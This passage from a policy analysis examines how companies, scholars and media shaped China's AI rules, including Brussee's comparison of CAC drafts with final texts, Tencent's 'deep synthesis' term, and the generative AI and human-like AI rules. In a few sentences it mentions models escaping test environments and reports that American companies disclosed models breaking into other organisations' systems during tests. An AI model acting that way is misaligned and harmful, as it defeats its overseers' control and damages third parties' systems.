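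Distinctive wording is the closest thing to proof of influence. If a final rule repeats an unusual phrase from a company's submission, coincidence is unlikely. But officials and outsiders can each take ideas from the other, as Teets found with the Charity Law, and outsiders who want officials to listen have good reason to borrow official language. Testimony can also be unreliable. Dür notes that lobbyists tend to exaggerate their impact, decision-makers insist on their independence, and both misremember. A drafter's admission that a clause came from a company is therefore more credible than the company's own claim to have supplied it.

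In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends later work that treats the strength of evidence as a matter of degree, using Bayes's rule:

odds of influence after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there was influence ÷ chance of the evidence if there was none)

An unusual phrase that appears in both a company's submission and the final text may be stronger evidence of influence than several meetings. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher starts by thinking there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company influenced a clause. She then learns that its founder met the minister. If such a meeting would happen 90 percent of the time with influence and 60 percent of the time without it, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, and the probability rises to only 27 percent. If she instead finds an unusual phrase from the company's submission in the final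 text, and puts the chance of that at 50 percent with influence and 5 percent without it, the odds rise tenfold and the probability reaches 71 percent.

Collier's addendum also notes that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. For example, proving that a ministry's pressure contributed to a change doesn't rule out that a company's letter did too.

### How researchers measure influence

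Dür compares three methods for measuring influence. One is process tracing, in which the researcher reconstructs the steps from a lobbyist's request to the decision. It can show how influence worked but tends to underestimate it, because the researcher may take a missing record of a step as proof that the step never happened. This is a serious problem in China, where many of the relevant conversations take place in private.

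Another method is to ask people which groups they think had influence. The answers cover every channel, including private ones, but they are only impressions. Dür found that campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power over European trade policy. Outside experts may simply repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

The remaining method compares the outcome with what each actor wanted. It can detect the effects of secret lobbying, but it tends to overestimate influence because it also counts changes that other people brought about. Dür recommends combining methods with opposite biases, though he admits that researchers may not know what to conclude when the results disagree.

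Measures of influence based on reputation and on outcomes can disagree badly. Oeri and colleagues surveyed 312 participants in Swiss energy policy and compared the answers with submissions to official consultations. Organisations with larger political budgets were considered more influential, both by themselves and by others, but achieved less of what they wanted. One possible reason is that organisations spend most when the government is heading in a direction they dislike. A researcher who relied on reputation and one who relied on outcomes would draw opposite conclusions about whether money helps.

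Measuring success also requires a starting point. In a study of European legislation that Dür describes, Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz compared how far a group's ideal was from a ministry's initial position with how far it was from the final one:

gain = distance from ideal to starting point − distance from ideal to final rule

Suppose rules are scored for strictness from 0 to 10, and a company's ideal rule would score 2. If the draft scores 9 and the final rule 6, the company has gained 3 points, because the rule has moved from 7 points away from its ideal to 4. But if the rules already in force scored 3, only 1 point from its ideal, the company has lost 3 points compared with having no new rule. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) confirms that assessments of success differ depending on whether they account for this "reversion point", the situation if no decision is made.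 A Chinese lab may therefore be worse off than before the CAC proposed a rule, even if the final rule is softer than the draft. Officials could also publish a harsher draft than they intend to keep, so that they have room to make concessions.

None of these methods is easy to apply to the CAC, because it doesn't publish the comments it receives and researchers have to guess what most commenters wanted. But researchers can measure how much its texts change.

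### Brussee's comparison of drafts and final texts

In an article published in January 2026, Brussee compared the CAC's drafts with its final texts. He gathered the regulations, departmental rules and normative documents on the CAC's website from 2014, when the State Council put it in charge of online content, to the end of 2023. He found 49 final documents and 33 public drafts. Eight of the drafts had no final version yet, which left 25 pairs to compare.

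Because the study covered a single agency, differences between agencies in budget or bureaucratic culture could not explain its results. The CAC also seemed unlikely to be swayed by consultation, since scholars had described it as single-mindedly interested in security and dominant over other internet regulators. If even its drafts changed substantially after publication, the view that little can change at that stage was too simple.

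Brussee tested four hypotheses:

- Drafts change more on topics where the CAC has weaker policy preferences of its own.
- Drafts change more on topics that are socially contentious.
- The number of agencies involved makes little difference, because the CAC is strong enough to get its way.
- Drafts change more when they deal with new technologies or introduce new methods of regulation.

To test the first two, he sorted the documents into six topics by hand and judged each topic himself.

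| Topic | Strength of the CAC's preferences | Social contention |
|---|---|---|
| AI and algorithms | Moderate | High |
| Consumer protection, including personal data | Low | High |
| Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | High | Low |
| Data exports | Moderate | Low |
| Online content | High | High |
| The CAC's own procedures | High | Low |

He measured bureaucratic complexity by counting the agencies that issued each document. Regulations that the CAC drafted for the State Council have no co-issuers, so he gave them a value of five to reflect the involvement of other departments. For novelty, he checked whether a document introduced something new instead of carrying out specific instructions from above, whether its title included "trial" or "provisional", and whether earlier rules had covered its subject. He classified eight of the 25 documents as novel, including the rules on recommendation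 algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI.

Brussee's findings depend heavily on these judgements. He had to assume which topics people found contentious, because he could not read their comments. He also rated only consumer protection as low in policy preference, so any difference between "low" and "high" documents might come from something else particular to consumer protection.

### The two similarity measures

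Brussee measured change by comparing the vocabulary of each draft with that of its final version. Both his measures run from 0 to 1, and a low score means the CAC changed the draft a lot.

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either:

Jaccard = |D ∩ F| ÷ |D ∪ F|

Here D is the set of words in the draft and F the set in the final text. Cosine similarity uses word counts instead. It treats each text as a list of numbers, one for every word, and measures the angle between the two lists:

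cosine = Σ(dᵢ × fᵢ) ÷ (√Σdᵢ² × √Σfᵢ²)

In this formula, dᵢ is how many times word i occurs in the draft, and fᵢ is how many times it occurs in the final text.

Suppose a draft reads "providers must guarantee accurate output", and the final text reads "providers should promote accurate output". Each has five distinct words, and they share three: "providers", "accurate" and "output". Together they contain 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 distinct words, so the Jaccard similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. For the cosine similarity, each shared word adds 1 × 1 to the numerator, for a total of 3. The denominator is √5 × √5 = 5, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.60.

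The measures diverge further in longer texts. If a draft uses 100 different words ten times each, and the final version adds 25 new words used once each, Jaccard falls to 100/125, or 0.80. Cosine stays above 0.99 because the frequent words outweigh the rare ones. Jaccard is therefore better at detecting a new concept that appears only once or twice, such as a single new exemption, which can matter a great deal in legislation. Brussee reported both measures to check that his results did not depend on which one he used.

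### What Brussee found

Drafts changed more where the CAC had weaker preferences. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.53 for topics with weak preferences and 0.78 for those with strong ones, and cosine similarity showed the same pattern. A subheading in the article links "more overt policy preferences" to "more change", but the numbers and Brussee's own discussion show the opposite. Documents on online content, cybersecurity and the CAC's own procedures changed least, while those on personal data, data exports and AI changed more.

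Social contention had no clear effect overall, but Brussee noticed a difference between two contentious topics. Rules on online content, where people complain about the state, changed little, while rules on personal data, where they mostly complain about companies, changed a lot.

Rules issued by more agencies tended to change more. The number of issuers had a correlation of −0.25 with Jaccard similarity and −0.38 with cosine similarity, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one. Brussee had expected little effect, and took the result as a sign that the CAC still has to accommodate other parts of the bureaucracy.

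The correlation is weak, though Brussee calls it clear. Squaring the figures shows that the number of issuers accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in Jaccard similarity and 14 percent in cosine similarity. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, which with 25 pairs requires a correlation of about 0.40 in either direction. The relationship becomes much stronger without the Cybersecurity Review Measures of 2022, which had 13 issuers and hardly changed. Brussee suggests, plausibly, that this document was too closely tied to national security to leave much room for revision. If so, strong preferences can override the effect of having many issuers, and 25 pairs are too few to show how the two interact.

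Novel documents were amended about as much as others. This is surprising given the rule on generative AI, which had seven issuers and was the second most amended document in the set. Brussee thinks the rule may be an exception, or that it was less novel than it looked because it built on earlier rules for algorithms and deep synthesis.

### The internal feedback mechanism

Brussee concludes that conditions inside the state matter more than pressure from outside it. These conditions, which he calls the "internal feedback mechanism", are the interests, practices, power relations and formal constraints that determine how officials turn comments into changes. Officials accept some comments and reject others, but they also reinterpret what they hear in terms of their own goals.

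For example, a company might complain that a requirement will slow its work on generative AI. The CAC may care little about the company's costs, but falling behind the United States in AI would also be a security problem. Brussee suggests that businesses could have argued this in 2023, when the CAC narrowed and softened its generative AI rule. On his account, consultation helps officials see where security and development conflict and adjust the balance, without changing their basic priorities.

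The CAC may also listen when it has firm goals, because it may still need to know that its method won't work. The 2022 measures on data exports required security assessments that local CAC offices could not handle, and in the first year or two officials approved only a handful of exports. The CAC reversed many of the restrictions in 2024. Brussee thinks it would have done better to take companies' concerns more seriously at the start. Drafts on data exports were among those that changed more, so heavy editing does not guarantee a useful concession.

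The mechanism is a reasonable explanation of the pattern, but it doesn't establish that outsiders influenced the rules. The CAC might learn from a company's comment that a requirement would hurt the industry, or it might learn this from MIIT, which has its own reasons to raise the problem. If MIIT would have done so anyway, the comment made no difference. Other explanations give more weight to the state of the economy or the leadership's changing priorities, and Brussee's data can't separate the effects of those from the effects of what happens inside the bureaucracy.

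### What the comparison cannot detect

Brussee acknowledges that 25 cases are too few to establish causation, especially as his factors overlap. For example, several ministries may claim a topic on which the leadership also has no settled view. The small number is less of a problem for describing the period, because he covered every pair he could find, than for predicting what will happen to the next draft.

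Because the comments are secret, a similarity score can measure how much a text changed but not whether it moved towards what commenters wanted. The score could be equally low if the CAC had made a rule stricter in response to the police or looser in response to Alibaba. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of influence than a change that follows a documented submission.

Private consultation may also continue while the public comment period is open. Geopolitechs describes how this worked for the Network Data Security Management Regulations, which the State Council approved in August 2024. The Ministry of Justice sought opinions from government agencies, companies, industry associations and scholars, did fieldwork, and held several symposiums with companies and associations. It then revised the text repeatedly with the CAC. Comparing the public draft with the final regulations would not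 separate the effects of these steps from those of the emailed comments. Brussee cautions that his conclusions apply only to public consultation and that closed-door talks could have more impact.

Counting words also ignores their meaning. If a draft reads "providers must keep user records" and the final text reads "providers must not keep user records", the Jaccard similarity is 5/6, or 0.83, and the cosine similarity is 0.91. Both scores indicate little change, even though the CAC has reversed the rule. Rewriting every sentence without changing any obligation would produce a low score. These errors may partly cancel out across many documents, but 25 is a small sample, and seeing how a particular rule changed requires reading it clause by clause.

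A comparison that begins with the published draft also cannot capture earlier influence. Dür imagines a researcher who sees a European law pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups were ineffective, when they had shaped the proposal before it became public. A Chinese lab that got what it wanted during drafting would have no reason to ask for changes later, so its influence would appear in Brussee's data as unchanged text.

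Brussee recommends that the CAC publicly explain, after each consultation, how it used the comments. Researchers now have to match its revisions to the few submissions that companies and scholars choose to publish, which may not be the ones that influenced the revisions most.

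## Ideas that companies and scholars supply before a rule is drafted

Agenda setting is the stage of policymaking when officials decide which problem needs a rule and what to call it. Outsiders who influence either choice can shape the rule from its first draft onward. A company, several sociologists and a magazine influenced the CAC's first two major AI rules in this way, which cover recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Groups of law professors are now trying to do the same for a general AI law, which the government has promised but not published.

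### The policy funnel

The fullest account of this stage comes from Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. He starts with the finished rule, picks out its unusual terms and requirements, and follows each one backwards through state media, company reports, academic work and conversations with people who advised the drafters. He describes the route as a "policy funnel" with four layers:

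- Real-world roots are the economic, social and technological conditions that create a need for a rule and limit what officials can do about it.
- Xi Jinping's worldview and Party ideology determine how officials understand the problem.
- The "world of ideas" contains the academics, journalists, think tanks and corporate lobbyists who argue over proposals. Sheehan considers it the most complex layer and often the most consequential.
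- The Party and state bureaucracies, led so far by the CAC, turn some of these ideas into text.

Ideas move back and forth between the layers rather than passing through them in order, and an agency can raise a problem with those above it as well as receive instructions. By 2020 the CAC had made itself the main regulator of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan credits it with getting both topics into the Central Committee document that then called for rules on them.

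Working backwards from finished rules finds the ideas that officials adopted but misses those they ignored, so it can overstate the influence of companies and scholars. If fifty companies had proposed friendlier vocabulary for their products and officials had adopted one proposal, this method would find only that one.

### From deepfakes to deep synthesis

A face-swapped clip from a 1994 television drama made synthetic video a political problem in China. An internet user known as "Face Change Bro" posted the clip in February 2019, having replaced one famous actress's face with another's. It spread immediately, people argued about copyright and actors' incomes, and within two days he had removed it and apologised. Two months later a subcommittee of the legislature announced an amendment to the civil code that banned using information technology to fabricate a person's likeness. The subcommittee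 said that "some ministries" had raised the issue.

The face-swapping app Zao came out in August 2019 and reached the top of Apple's Chinese app store within days. Users and newspapers worried about privacy and misinformation, and journalists asked the CAC's deputy director what he would do about it. In November the CAC and two other agencies issued a rule on online audio and video. It banned the use of deep learning to create fake news and required conspicuous labels on false material made that way. Sheehan thinks the rule was probably a hasty response to Zao, and its scope was vague.

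The usual Chinese term at this point was *shendu weizao*, literally "deep forgery", a translation of "deepfake". Tencent had commercial reasons to dislike the term, because it owns streaming platforms, a film studio and popular online games, all of which could use AI-generated content. In May 2020 its in-house think tank, the Tencent Research Institute, published a report proposing *shendu hecheng*, "deep synthesis", instead.

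The institute's researchers called it "amateur and unscientific" to describe all AI-generated content as deepfakes. They listed uses in entertainment, education and health care, and reviewed American and European bills as well as China's own rules. They accepted that fraud, misinformation and election interference were dangers and that some regulation might be necessary, but advised governments not to rush. Sheehan considers the report self-interested but well researched, and agrees with them that "deep synthesis" was the more accurate term.

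The phrase "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. Seven months later, the Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes", but the CAC used the new phrase in the title of its January 2022 draft. The word "deepfake" appeared only in an accompanying article, which explained that the draft was a response to the Central Committee's call.

This is strong evidence of influence, because the phrase is distinctive and Sheehan could date its origin. It seems unlikely to have reached the title of a regulation if Tencent had not promoted it. However, Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent's lobbyists asked the CAC to use the term or the drafters picked it up from policy debates. Tencent influenced the vocabulary either way, but in the second case it did so through a public report, without needing officials to consult the company.

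### What Tencent gained and what it did not

Tencent gained a neutral name for a technology it wanted to sell, but it didn't get the restraint its researchers had recommended. The draft appeared 20 months after their report, and the binding rule ten months after that. The CAC kept the conspicuous labels from 2019 and added other duties. Providers must review users' requests and the system's output, and digitally watermark everything the system generates or edits. Companies that only supply technical support to such services must also carry out security assessments and file their algorithms with the state.

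The report may even have made things worse for Tencent by widening the rule. Regulators had been thinking mostly about swapped faces. To show how useful the technology was, the institute's researchers discussed many other kinds of AI-generated media under the same heading, and the CAC then regulated nearly all of them, including generated text and image enhancement. Sheehan is cautious about drawing this link because officials may have planned a broad rule anyway. If the report did widen the rule, Tencent influenced it but did not get the outcome it wanted.

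### The founder and the delivery riders

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, unintentionally helped start the process that led to the algorithm rule. In December 2016 he told the business magazine *Caijing* that his news app, Toutiao, only matched readers with what interested them, should not teach them values and did not need an editor-in-chief. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, argued in an editorial that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

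The criticism grew through 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Zhang apologised and promised to bring the company's algorithms into line with national values. The Party would probably have objected to Toutiao whatever he had said, because the app took the choice of news away from people the Party could hold responsible. But the interview gave his critics a clear statement to attack.

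Article 20 of the final rule also protects workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, including their rights to pay and rest. Sheehan traces this provision to "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long investigation that the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. China then had about 6 million food delivery riders, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, set deadlines and calculated pay. As the companies competed, they cut delivery times and pay so far that riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic to keep up. The investigation relied on Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying riders and had drawn on American research into algorithms.

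The article caused a public outcry. Ele.me gave customers a button to wait five more minutes and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time, which many commentators dismissed as cosmetic. In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Later that month seven agencies, including the CAC, told delivery companies to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC published its draft rule on recommendation algorithms in August. Sheehan lists Article 20 among the additions after that draft, but he writes that the draft already included worker protections, so the idea predated public comment.

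Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had led to these provisions. This is strong evidence because it comes from the drafting side, not the magazine. Regulators might have turned to delivery riders anyway, since Xi had begun a campaign for "common prosperity" and they were already cracking down on large internet companies. The campaign probably did make officials more receptive, but it does not explain why an internet regulator whose main job is controlling content wrote a clause about rest. The guidelines of July 2021 also dealt with low incomes and missing insurance, both of which the magazine had described.

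Companies can also lose at this stage, as this case shows. An engineering manager at one of the two platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan said in its public registry filing that its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. The benefit to riders is less certain, and Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that their work is still gruelling and precarious.

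Officials accepted the problem when sociologists and a magazine under a state-owned publisher described it, but treated collective action by the riders themselves as a threat. Police often detained strike leaders, and they arrested a prominent labour organiser soon after an Ele.me driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages in January 2021. Grömping and Teets found that authoritarian governments generally share this preference for expertise over advocacy.

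### Whom the drafters consult

For both rules, organised consultation began well before drafting. In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content. The alliance consists of companies, universities and state institutions, and CAICT leads it in practice. CAICT ran the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It held workshops with leading platform companies and wrote a pledge in which companies promised to protect user data and respect users' choices. By 2020 the alliance was certifying news recommendation systems against requirements the committee had drafted.

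In January 2020 the committee also asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes and to send any recommendations. Companies could therefore give the regulator written advice two years before the deep synthesis draft. Sheehan reconstructed this work from a slide deck on the alliance's website, and he gives no example of a company's recommendation that made it into the rule. The committee is good evidence of companies' access to the CAC and of how the CAC learned about the technology, but not of any particular company's influence.

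Once drafting starts, the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Some offer general comments, others write parts of the text, and the agency sometimes forms an official drafting group. Its choice of experts depends partly on which of its bureaus is in charge, because bureau heads have their own networks and may prefer engineers or lawyers. The final text does not name the responsible bureau, but the address for public comments provides a clue. The Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have drafted the first two rules, and the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau the 2023 draft on generative AI. A lab could therefore spend years building ties with one bureau while a different one drafts the rule it cares about.

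The CAC does not always publish the names of its advisers. Some scholars publicise their advisory role, and the agency occasionally announces a panel of legal advisers. Company staff have less reason to publicise their involvement, so the public record probably overstates academics' influence relative to industry's.

### The scholars' draft laws

Legal scholars have written complete drafts of a general AI law and published them as "expert suggestion drafts", which have no official standing. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released an early one in August 2023, which DigiChina published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023). Its main device was a "negative list" of products and services for which developers would need a permit. Developers would only have to register products and services that were not on the list. In March 2024 a group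 led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published a competing draft, which placed heavier duties on what it called "critical" AI.

Law scholars at Zhejiang University released another draft on 24 September 2026. Red Star News (2026) reports that they cut it from 174 articles to 99 over five rounds of revision. The draft grades what an AI system can do, how reliable its judgement is and what people ask it to do. Sun Xiaoxia, the director of the university's digital law institute, argues that AI is dangerous when these three do not match.

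| What the draft grades | Levels | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to act | Four, from assistance to autonomous execution | Autonomy, permission to use tools, length of continuous operation, power to change its surroundings |
| Cognitive maturity | Four, from basic to "highly controlled" | Accuracy, robustness, recognition of errors, whether a human can take over |
| Task | Three, from low to high impact | Severity and likelihood of harm, number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible |

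Tasks that affect life and health, personal freedom, court decisions or public safety would count as high-impact by default. The draft bans some uses however low their impact. Sun says, for example, that AI can analyse medical images quickly, but letting it diagnose the most difficult cases alone would be a mismatch. He thinks a system that performs poorly should move to simpler tasks instead of going to waste.

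This scheme suits a hospital buying a diagnostic tool better than it suits a frontier lab. The draft calls for assessing a specific version of a system in a specific use and setting, but the developer of a general model cannot list all its uses in advance. Some frontier risks also don't depend on the task. For example, a model could escape control during a test exercise that looked harmless. The draft does cover research and testing, and its top level for ability to act describes today's AI agents quite well. Sun acknowledges that the scholars still have to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap would count as a mismatch, and a frontier lab's obligations would depend on both.

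The Zhejiang group has disclosed more about its consultations than the CAC usually does. Its members visited more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou and leading internet firms, and exchanged views with ministries. They were also studying two local regulations for the city at the time. Red Star News does not name the companies, so its report doesn't show whether DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are both based in Hangzhou, took part.

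The visits seem to have influenced the draft. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *Zhejiang University's Proposed AI Law Is Out* (2026) said that it addresses companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Since the companies also had a documented chance to complain, this is reasonable evidence that industry influenced the professors. The professors have not yet shown that they can influence the state.

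### The AI law in official plans

In 2023 Sheehan expected China to release a comprehensive AI law in the years ahead. Chinese authorities have since made a series of promises about such a law, some firmer than others.

| Date | Source | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council legislative plans | Preparation of a draft AI law for the legislature |
| October 2024 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Legislation "advancing in an orderly manner" |
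| 2025 | State Council legislative plan | Work on AI legislation, with no named draft law |
| March 2026 | Justice minister He Rong | Faster research on legislation for AI and other fields |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council legislative plan | Faster "comprehensive legislation" on AI's healthy development |
| 11 May 2026 | Legislature's annual plan | Research and drafting, with review if circumstances allow |
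| 31 July 2026 | NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi | A faster legislative process for the AI law |
| 3 November 2026 | NDRC official Wang Ruomeng | Faster "foundational, comprehensive" legislation |

The 2024 entry shows that access to a ministry can produce little. MLex's *China's AI legislation is advancing in an orderly manner, ministry says* (2024) explains that the ministry was replying to a proposal on the generative AI industry from the Chinese Peasants and Workers Democratic Party, one of the small parties that the Communist Party allows to advise it. The party had submitted the proposal at that year's political meetings. The official reply's sentence about legislation did not commit the ministry to anything, and the following year the State Council's plan no longer included the draft law.

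The law returned in the May 2026 plans, though not as an urgent item. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told *Legal Daily* that the legislature had listed it among its preparatory projects. In July, TMTPost carried a stronger statement from the NDRC, in which Jiang promised faster work on the law as a way to balance development and safety.

Scholars disagree more about when China should pass an AI law than about what it should contain. Zhi favoured rules for particular sectors first and a general law once conditions were right. He argued that AI's uses differ so much that a general law could end up as a set of empty principles, and that court cases and local experiments would show what works. He also wanted to move algorithm filing and safety assessments from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, which would give them more authority. Dai Xin of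 Peking University thought a law should mainly provide a framework that settles which social values the industry must consider and which bodies decide what. Zhong (2026), in *How Should Legislation Tackle the Problems of AI Governance?*, describes a rough consensus among academics that China can neither cover everything at once in a single law nor leave the technology unchecked.

### The NDRC statement of November 2026

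At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised a general law and separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, Caixin reports. Safety standards and ethical norms would cover the technology's whole life cycle.

Phoenix's *China Fits a "Safety Valve" to AI* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, describes further measures that would affect companies. Transition periods and official guidance would help them comply. In particular sectors, companies could try out products in regulatory sandboxes, under supervision and with more room for error. Officials would regularly review the rules and revise outdated ones. Developers and operators would have to strengthen their risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

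Much of this matches what outsiders had requested. Zhi had called for sandboxes and tolerance of mistakes in July, and the Zhejiang scholars wanted lighter burdens on companies. But the match is weak evidence of influence, because the outline of China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 had already called for exploring sandboxes, and Zhi and Wang could both have taken the idea from there. Wang promised speed while Zhi advised waiting, although a framework law with separate sector rules could satisfy both.

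Incident disclosure is harder to explain as a favour to industry, since it exposes companies to embarrassment and penalties. Phoenix connects the statement to events earlier in 2026, when American companies revealed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In Sheehan's funnel, these events are real-world roots, and they could have persuaded officials without help from any Chinese scholar or lab.

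Once an official draft of the law appears, researchers can compare its wording with the scholars' dated texts. If the draft grades AI systems by ability, maturity and task, for example, that would be evidence of the Zhejiang group's influence, just as "deep synthesis" is evidence of Tencent's.

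## Two rules followed from draft to final text

The CAC published a draft rule on generative AI in April 2023 and one on human-like AI services in December 2025, and it revised both before adopting them. Most of the changes helped companies. The CAC changed several provisions that lawyers and scholars had publicly criticised, which is better evidence of influence than a meeting with regulators or a shared goal. But other ministries, competition with the United States and the CAC's own second thoughts could explain many of the same changes.

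### Generative AI, April to July 2023

The CAC released the generative AI draft on 11 April 2023, 132 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Comments closed on 10 May, and the final text was published on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. According to Brussee, the 64 days between the end of comments and publication made this one of the CAC's fastest revisions. Few people expected the rewrite, and none of the ten experts whose views of the draft DigiChina collected in April explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul.

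| Provision | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All uses of generative AI | Only services offered to the public in China |
| Responsibility for output | The provider answers for everything its system generates | The provider must take "sufficient measures" against prohibited content |
| Support for industry | Less prominent | A new section on innovation and development |
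| Status | Ordinary measures | "Interim" measures |
| Issuers | CAC | CAC and six other agencies |

The draft's hardest demand came from the rules for websites, where whoever produces, hosts or spreads content is legally responsible for it. Applied to chatbots, this meant the CAC would judge a provider by its model's output, not by the precautions it had taken. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day and one answer in 100,000 contains something prohibited. Under the draft, the provider would have been liable for ten violations a day, however good its filters were. Under the final text, it could defend itself by showing that its filters were adequate.

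Providers would also have been unable to judge some violations in advance. Brussee borrows an example from Jeremy Daum, a scholar who writes for the website China Law Translate. A picture of a dragon is false if someone presents it as a photograph of an animal, but it can be an accurate depiction of folklore. The provider can't know which use the customer has in mind.

The narrower scope probably mattered even more to the labs. Slaughter and May's *Full Steam Ahead* explains that the final text does not apply to organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A lab can therefore train, test and use a model internally, and a factory can use one to run its machines, without falling under the rule. The CAC still controls what the public reads, but a model can escape a test environment before release, so this concession to industry also left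 a frontier risk outside the rule.

### Who had asked for a softer rule

On 24 April 2023, Xu Xu and several co-authors published an article with five suggestions for improving the draft, which had come out 13 days earlier and was open for comment for another 16 days. Brussee cites it as one of several critical articles that Chinese experts both published and submitted to the CAC. The experts recommended a softer approach that would protect technological development.

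Dated submissions that precede a rule change are rare in Chinese AI policy. This one shows that experts asked for something like what they got, but it doesn't show which edits, if any, came from them. Brussee does not match the five suggestions to articles of the final rule, and almost anyone in the industry might have made a general request to leave room for technology.

The companies' role is harder to document. Brussee reports that the draft worried businesses, but he does not cite a submission from any of them or mention a lab founder. He suggests that businesses may have presented slower development as a security risk, but this is a guess about what would have persuaded the CAC.

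Another possible explanation for the exemption is pressure from other agencies. The CAC published the draft alone, but six other agencies also signed the final rule, including the planning ministry (NDRC), the industry ministry (MIIT) and the science ministry. These three have reasons to protect the AI industry. If they agreed to sign only after the CAC had narrowed the scope, the rule would have included the exemption even without public comments. Both explanations could also be true, since an MIIT official who wanted the exemption could have used the experts' articles to argue for it.

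A less political explanation is that the CAC wrote the draft in haste. The agency took about four months, and none of its earlier policy documents had used the term "generative artificial intelligence". Some of what it later removed may have been mistakes. CAC staff could have found a few of these without help, but they seem less likely to have discovered on their own that the rule's central principle was unworkable.

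The rewrite did not weaken the CAC's control over what public chatbots may produce. Providers still had to uphold core socialist values, and the standards committee TC260 later told them how to test for prohibited content. Even the word "interim", which Brussee treats as a downgrade, did little to limit the CAC, since it makes tightening the rules later as easy to justify as relaxing them.

### Human-like AI, December 2025 to April 2026

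The rule on human-like AI covers chatbots that imitate a human personality and engage with users' emotions, such as virtual girlfriends. Its 2025 draft was already "interim" and applied only to services for the public, two of the concessions that companies had gained in 2023. The CAC may have been anticipating objections or just reusing familiar wording. Either way, a comparison that starts with the 2025 draft would not show these concessions.

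Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures* records that the CAC consulted on the rule from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. The CAC adopted it on 10 April with the NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation. The rule took effect on 15 July, which gave companies 96 days to prepare, compared with 33 in 2023.

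The CAC's notice asked people to send comments to its network management technology bureau. Sheehan had linked the earlier AI drafts to two other bureaus, so companies may have had to deal with new officials.

The table compares the draft with the final text. It uses the English translation of the draft that accompanies Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the final text into Japanese.

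| Provision | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that simulate human traits and interact emotionally with users | Only services with *continuing* emotional interaction |
| Training data | Separate consent before training on any user interaction data | Separate consent only where that data is sensitive personal information |
| Talk of suicide or self-harm | A human operator takes over, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
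| Two hours of continuous use | A reminder to stop for a while | A reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| Minors | A guardian must consent to emotional companionship for anyone under 18 | No virtual partners or relatives for anyone under 18; a guardian must consent to other services for under-14s |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives; help with setting up emergency contacts | Guidance, risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help |
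| Size that triggers a safety assessment | One million registered or 100,000 monthly users | The same |
| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The comments submitted to the CAC are not public. Most of the people who commented publicly were lawyers and scholars. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei of the law firm Han Kun published an assessment on 4 January, while the consultation was open. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, went through the draft in detail. Daum and the Chinese legal scholar Hong Yanqing each criticised or tried to improve particular provisions. Companies' objections mostly reached the public second-hand. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), for example, mentions warnings that rigid rules would impede innovation but does not name the companies that gave them.

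### Which chatbots the rule covers

Almost any modern chatbot can sound human and respond to a user's feelings, so the draft's definition could have covered all of them. Jia and Long thought "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition. Geopolitechs raised the same problem and asked whether a language tutor or academic assistant would count.

The final text adds the word "continuing" and lists services that fall outside the rule, including customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. These exclusions are conditional, so a work assistant that carries on a continuing emotional interaction with its user is still covered.

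This change closely matches what the commentators wanted, and Geopolitechs had used the word "ongoing" when it discussed whether the rule would cover a virtual pet. But "ongoing" is an obvious word choice, unlike "deep synthesis", and several people had noticed the same gap. The match is good evidence that the drafters addressed a known problem, but it does little to show who prompted them to.

Hong's proposal is more useful for tracing influence because it was unusual. Hong belongs to TC260 and often takes part in drafting standards. As Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, describe it, his test had three criteria:

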